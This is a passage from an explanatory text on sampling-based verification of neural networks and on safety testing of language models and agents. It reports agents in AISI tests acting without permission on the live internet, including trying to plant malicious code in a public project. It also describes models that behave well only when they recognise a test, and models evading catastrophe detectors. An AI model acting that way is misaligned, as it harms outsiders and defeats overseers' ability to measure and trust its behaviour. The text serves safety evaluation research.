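Baluta and colleagues developed PROVERO to provide the confidence level that Webb's method lacks. The user chooses a threshold θ, an error allowance η and a risk δ. PROVERO then tests whether the failure probability p is at most θ. A "yes" supports p ≤ θ + η with confidence 1 − δ, and a "no" supports p > θ. The input distribution can have any form, as long as the tool can draw independent samples from it.

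With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a single estimate based on the Chernoff bound takes over 55 million samples, whatever the true value of p. But if 30 per cent of inputs fail, PROVERO needs only 4,246 samples to show that p is above 10 per cent.

It saves samples by trying easier questions before harder ones. Each test has two thresholds, θ_1 < θ_2, and distinguishes p ≤ θ_1 from p > θ_2 with

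N = (√(3θ_1) + √(2θ_2))² / (θ_2 − θ_1)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. The gap between the thresholds is squared in the denominator, so wide gaps are cheap. PROVERO starts with the gap from 0 to θ, which can justify an early "yes", and the gap from θ + η to 1, which can justify an early "no". If neither settles the matter, it halves the gaps and tries again. The last test uses the narrow gap from θ to θ + η. Every test could be wrong, so each gets only a share of the total risk δ.

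When θ_1 = 0, the formula reduces to 2·ln(1/δ)/θ, and the test returns "yes" only if no sample fails. PROVERO's opening test is therefore a zero-failure test with twice the usual number of points.

Baluta and colleagues tried PROVERO on 38 networks, drawing samples uniformly around test pictures. For 33 digit classifiers with 3,010 to 88,500 hidden units, it took about 80,000 samples per picture with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. For the large photo classifiers, with θ and η both at 0.001, the reported averages for individual networks ranged from about 640,000 to 750,000 samples. PROVERO gave a "yes" or "no" in more than 95 per cent of cases on the digit classifiers and more than 98 per cent on the photo classifiers. ERAN was inconclusive on over half of the digit inputs once each pixel could change by more than 0.05.

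However, a "yes" from ERAN rules out every failure within the distance, while a "yes" from PROVERO with both values at 0.001 allows up to one input in 500 to fail. For a picture with no failures nearby, the zero-failure bound gives the same upper limit from about 2,300 random points. With its extra samples, PROVERO can also accept pictures with a few failures and justify a "no" when there are many.

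*ProCerDCL* (2026), which tests compiler-optimised networks, uses PROVERO's formula only as a cap on the number of samples. It checks the results after each batch and can stop early, but it can also reach the cap without a verdict. Because each check is another chance for error, it divides the risk δ among all the planned checks.

Baluta and colleagues also argue that the share of failures around a picture matters even when there is an attacker. One defence, *randomized smoothing*, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. It works better with a network that misclassifies few of the points around the picture than with one that misclassifies most of them, even if the first network's nearest failure is closer to the picture.

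Baluta and colleagues also measured how far a picture could change before PROVERO stopped returning "yes", and compared this distance with the smallest change that each of two attack methods needed. The average correlations were 0.86 and 0.84, with 25 pictures per network, although one correlation was only 0.39. They propose using this distance to compare networks, but the correlations were calculated across pictures within each network. The correlations also don't set a lower limit on the change an attacker needs. The linear classifier in the previous section almost never failed under random noise, but it still failed after a tiny change chosen to make it fail.

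### Learning where an agent fails

Taking hundreds of thousands of samples is practical when each is one run of a network, but much harder when each is a test drive. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a car company that can accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident that its car meets this limit, the company would have to test it for at least 100 million miles.

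Splitting doesn't help much here either, because a test records only whether the car crashed, not how close it came to crashing. Uesato and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the road. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often during training.

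To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails.

Estimating the failure probability takes more care, because dangerous starts are now overrepresented. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting the results, as Paven suggested for unrepresentative test sets. If dangerous starts appear 50 times as often as they should, each fall among them counts as one fiftieth of a fall. Uesato and colleagues show that oversampling starts in proportion to the square root of their failure probability gives the most precise estimate, so a start that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure should be tested ten times as often.

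They tested a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. An episode is one complete run of the agent. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the times with the predictor include its training:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
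| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure probability, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure probability, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows had to lie within a factor of three of the true value 95 per cent of the time. For the humanoid, random testing needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training used. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so the tester could not rank those 36. Using the predictor to choose a version gave one that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select.

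The method assumes that the distribution of starting conditions is known and easy to sample, and that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where its predecessors failed. It returns an estimate of the failure probability, not an upper limit on it. The estimate is correct on average if every start that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor assigns a very low risk to a dangerous start, most test runs will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the estimate from those tests if they include several failures.

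### SAVER and adjustable limits

Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) return to plain independent samples in *SAVER*. Their toolbox measures how far each output lies outside a permitted set, with negative values for outputs inside it. It can determine whether the outputs stay in the set with probability 1 − Δ and, if they don't, how far the set must expand. The user supplies the input distribution, and the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β.

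SAVER offers two sample sizes. One comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error in the whole measured distribution of distances to ε:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

The other comes from *scenario optimization*, which expands or shrinks the set until it just contains every sampled output:

N ≥ (1/Δ) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. With β = 0.001, the three examples in the paper need these numbers of samples:

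| Example | Required probability | DKW | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with extreme inputs | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 |
| Noisy picture of the digit 7 | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 90% | 381 | 126 |

In the aircraft example, the network steers using noisy camera images, and the aircraft should be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres. It met this requirement less than 90 per cent of the time. The toolbox widened the limit to 1.9 metres with DKW and to 2.25 metres with the scenario method. The DKW limit is tighter partly because it supports a weaker claim. In all three examples ε equals Δ, so a DKW limit that holds for 90 per cent of the samples is guaranteed to hold for only 80 per cent of cases in general.

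The scenario method is closely related to the zero-failure bound. Let q be the distance that outputs exceed with probability Δ. The largest of N sampled distances is below q only if all N are, and for a continuous distribution the chance of this is (1 − Δ)^N. For the 99.9 per cent example, 6,905 samples would therefore be enough, a little over half the number SAVER uses. By the same calculation, an engineer who widens a single limit to the largest value observed does not need a fresh sample to justify it, provided this rule was fixed in advance.

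Both sample sizes are valid only for independent draws. SobolBox spreads its sample points evenly instead, so these sample sizes give no confidence level for its verdicts.

### Combining samples with proofs

Proof tools can also give firm upper and lower limits on a failure probability. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, calculate these limits by dividing the problem into smaller cases. For the example network with uniform inputs, a tool might prove that the property holds below 0.52 and above 0.53, and fails everywhere between 0.522 and 0.528. The failure probability must then lie between 0.6 and 1 per cent. Further division would narrow the range towards the true 0.8 per cent.

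In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network is safe under a given input distribution. They use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divide the input space into regions with a regression tree, a simple model that splits data by one input at a time. Because the random points only guide the search, an unlucky sample should widen the range or slow the search without making the result wrong.

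Other tools rely on samples for part of their guarantee. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a classifier keeps its answer with at least 95 per cent probability when a picture receives Gaussian noise. Exact probabilities are slow to compute for so many noisy pixels, so it estimates them by sampling and attaches a confidence level to the verdict. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to narrow the ranges that linear bound propagation assigns inside the network. It presents the new bounds as valid for every input in the region at a chosen confidence level, but this requires an assumption about the values that the samples missed.

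Conformal inference gives a weaker guarantee, about the next random input. An engineer measures the distance between the network's output and a predicted value at, say, 999 random inputs and sorts the distances. For the next input from the same distribution, the probability that the distance exceeds the 990th smallest is at most 1 per cent. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies this method to networks that label every pixel of an image. The inputs used to make the predictions can follow any distribution, but the 999 inputs must follow the same distribution as later ones.

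That distribution is often unknown, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for such cases. Such an estimate has to restrict the possible distributions, because otherwise a distribution could put all its weight on a single failing input, and the most cautious failure probability would be 1 for every network that can fail at all.

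## Sampled checks of language models, from 2024

A language model continues a text, called a prompt, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To check its safety, developers run it on a set of prompts or tasks and judge each response. This is again a property check, in which the prompts are the sampled points and the property might be that no response explains how to make a poison gas. Region proofs are not yet an alternative, because verification tools can handle only far smaller transformers.

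### Prompts without a box, properties without a formula

Zakrzewski could describe the permitted states of a fuel tank with a few lower and upper limits, and draw test points evenly between them. Prompts have no such limits, and a string of randomly chosen tokens is nearly always gibberish. Evaluators therefore write prompts, collect them from earlier use or have another language model generate them. A generator can supply as many independent prompts as the zero-failure bound requires, but the result applies only to prompts from that generator, which may differ from the prompts users write.

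Harm has no formula either, so a keyword rule, a person or another language model has to serve as the judge and classify each response. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a judge can make a vague property precise. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can become "GPT-4, when asked whether this code contains bugs, ends its answer with yes". The new property is either true or false, but the test then measures GPT-4's verdicts, which may be wrong.

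If a judge misses a random fifth of all failures, an upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the rate of reported failures becomes a limit of 0.0375 per cent on the rate of real ones. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no information about that kind. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge also flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will flag about 1,100 responses in a million, of which at most 100 are harmful.

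The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate rare failures, raises another problem in *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 outline of its research. If developers train a model against an automated detector of catastrophic outputs, a model smarter than the detector could learn to produce catastrophic outputs that the detector rates as safe.

### One prompt, many answers

The trained networks in earlier sections always gave the same output for the same input. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and usually the software then picks one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another, so each test point has a failure probability of its own. (If the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy sampling, the model is a fixed function again.)

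Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much checking a single answer can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 random answers to each request. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
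|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one false alarm is enough for a request to be counted. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would score 63 per cent. The judge's false alarm rate must have been lower on Olmo's answers, but its error rate could differ between models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

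The zero-failure bound still holds if the evaluator draws a new prompt and a new answer each time. If the evaluator instead draws ten thousand answers to one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt.

### No failures in 10,000 prompts

If a model answers 10,000 independent prompts without a failure, the bound puts its failure probability below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At that limit, a billion similar prompts would produce about 300,000 failures, and people send language models billions of prompts a day. An evaluator would have to see the model answer about three billion prompts without a failure to show that a billion prompts would cause no more than one failure on average.

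Real safety tests typically have hundreds or thousands of prompts. Many of these prompts are similar to one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

### Ten runs out of 122

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Evaluators can treat a whole run as one test point, so the property covers everything the agent does in that run. Zakrzewski suggested treating runs this way for control systems.

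The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted failures in such a test in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. Seven models made 122 attempts at cyber-security exercises on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

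Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval (Wilson's) would extend from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. But this figure combines very different models. AISI attributes one of the ten runs to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Anthropic's Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
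| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs, without any change in the models.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and other material online, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. One early failure may therefore have contributed to several others, so the intervals are too narrow.

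Even a perfect interval would apply only to these test conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. The public cannot use the models in this configuration, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The ten runs prove that the behaviour is possible, just as one output outside the allowed range is enough to fail a range check.

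The incident also revealed a risk in the testing itself. A fuel gauge network that fails a range check in a laboratory affects nobody, but these agents contacted real people during the test.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton at ARC tried to estimate failure probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 using 65,536 runs of a model. With so few runs, direct sampling would almost always find no failures, and the zero-failure bound would give the same upper limit of 4.6 × 10^-5 whatever the true probability.

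The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits and fragments of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. For each model and kind of text, the researchers ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find each token's true probability of being the top choice, then chose 256 rare tokens as targets.

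Two of the four methods use importance sampling to make failures more common in the sample. One favours input tokens that tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the numbers inside the model just before the model computes the token scores. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. It counts how many would produce the target token. The parts are uncorrelated by construction, but the method requires them to be independent, which is a stronger condition. For example, if x is spread evenly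 from −1 to 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The scoring penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4. The two importance sampling methods did best. The one that treats positions separately was better on the smaller models, and the random walk was better on the larger ones. QLD came next, and the bell curve method hardly improved on guessing the same probability for every token.

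An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. They use a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. On the unadjusted results, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no inputs that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

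Parulekar and Liu also adapted multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare failure through a series of more common stages. Splitting moves its sample points in small steps, which is difficult with text, so they applied it to the numbers inside the model. On average, its estimates were closer to the truth than QLD's, but they varied more. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

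Splitting inside the model has two drawbacks it did not have on images. It samples from a probability distribution fitted to the model's internal numbers, so a poor fit distorts the estimate. It also doesn't produce a prompt that causes the failure, so nobody can confirm the result by running the model.

It can also be an advantage to estimate an output's probability without finding a prompt that produces it. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function with 2^256 possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of 2^-256.

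All these tests used tiny models, inputs whose tokens were independent of each other, and failures that consisted of a single token. A developer worried about one token could filter it out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long texts or actions in the outside world.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tested full-sized models. They measured each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, including prompts that had not yet produced it. They then used the highest probabilities to forecast the risk from a larger number of prompts.

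The forecast uses a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Let p be the highest failure probability expected among n prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten prompts in the test set with the highest failure probabilities, then use it to extrapolate to larger n.

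Suppose the worst prompt expected among 100 has a failure probability of 10^-6, and the worst among 1,000 has 10^-3. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10^-1.5, or about 3 per cent, for 10,000 prompts and 10^-0.75, or about 18 per cent, for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

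A large deployment can also fail even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well.

Their main experiment concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each written by another model. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (geometric mean), compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. If these figures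 cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

Larger test sets made the forecasts more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Most of these tests counted only one specific harmful sentence as a failure, and not the same information in other words, because a single run of the model gives that sentence's exact probability. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues took 100 to 500 random answers per prompt and searched them for a keyword that indicated failure. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

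The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. A forecast also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the most dangerous in the test set. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured. They expect the line to extend to billions, but they have not tested it over that range.

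Measuring each prompt's failure probability by repeated sampling takes many answers. Angell and colleagues instead took answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This required 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions, not on conversations or agents.

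Another model then reworded 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion in the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst rewording. The first number is far too small to check by direct sampling, but samples from the most dangerous rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner. As with adversarial pictures, a small change that keeps the meaning can alter the result, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

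### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC wants to estimate failure probabilities by analysing a network's structure instead of running it on samples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by watching only for catastrophes would take around 10^18 samples, but someone who knows about these conditions can estimate each one's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10^-18.

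ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure that, when given to an algorithm, lets it estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Under this conjecture, called the *matching sampling principle*, the explanation is no larger in order of magnitude than the network, but it need not make sense to a person. The principle is unproven, and the explanation could be hard to find even if it exists.

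*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for one simple case, layered networks with random, untrained weights. The method resembles interval propagation, but it carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of a lower and an upper limit. It tracks each unit's mean, how pairs of units vary together and, for more accuracy, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve.

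For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The advantage was greater for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30 per cent when they were 100 times too small for sampling to estimate with a similar amount of computation. However, it often took longer to run because its code was not optimised for the hardware.

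The method does not yet work for trained networks, where particular higher-order departures from a bell curve can matter much more. With uniform inputs, the example network's output has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A bell curve with these values puts 0.035 per cent of outputs above the limit of 1, but the true figure is 0.8 per cent, 23 times as high. ARC hopes to build an explanation during training that identifies which departures to track, and expects this to be much harder than the random case.

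### When the model recognises the test

A test set is representative of real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. This condition fails if the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave. The ability to recognise such signs is called *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves well whenever it sees these signs, it fails only on prompts without them, and the test set may contain no such prompts.

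Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. If awareness were spread randomly over the prompts and always prevented failure, 7,940 of 10,000 passes would still count at the higher rate, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 0.03 to 0.038 per cent. With 99 per cent awareness, only 100 passes would count, and the limit would be 3 per cent. But awareness is unlikely to be random. Prompts that offer a chance to do serious harm may be especially likely to look like tests, in which case passes on the prompts that matter most wouldn't count. Evaluators often look for awareness in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't write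 down.

A model can also look worse than it is if it believes that the test scenario is fictional, because it may do things that it would not do if it recognised the people involved as real. AISI could not determine how far its agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario.

Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real prompt some probability, however small. An evaluator could then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under this distribution, including on prompts that don't look like tests. ARC likewise hopes that estimates computed from a model's weights could expose a model that behaves well on every training input but would misbehave in use. Both ideas need far better estimates than anyone can currently make for a large model.

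Developers can already make their tests more realistic by taking prompts from past use or from a small trial with real users, as Jones and colleagues suggest. People write these prompts for ordinary purposes, so the prompts should contain fewer signs of being a test, though they can't represent uses that don't exist yet.

They also propose continuing the measurements after release, when the samples can be drawn from real use and so represent it. If a company checks a random 1 per cent of a billion responses and a perfect judge finds no failures, the zero-failure bound is about 300 failures in the whole billion, compared with 300,000 after a test of 10,000 prompts. However, such a check finds a failure only after the response has reached a user. Preventing harm requires a monitor that can block an action as it happens, which AISI is now adding to its own evaluations.
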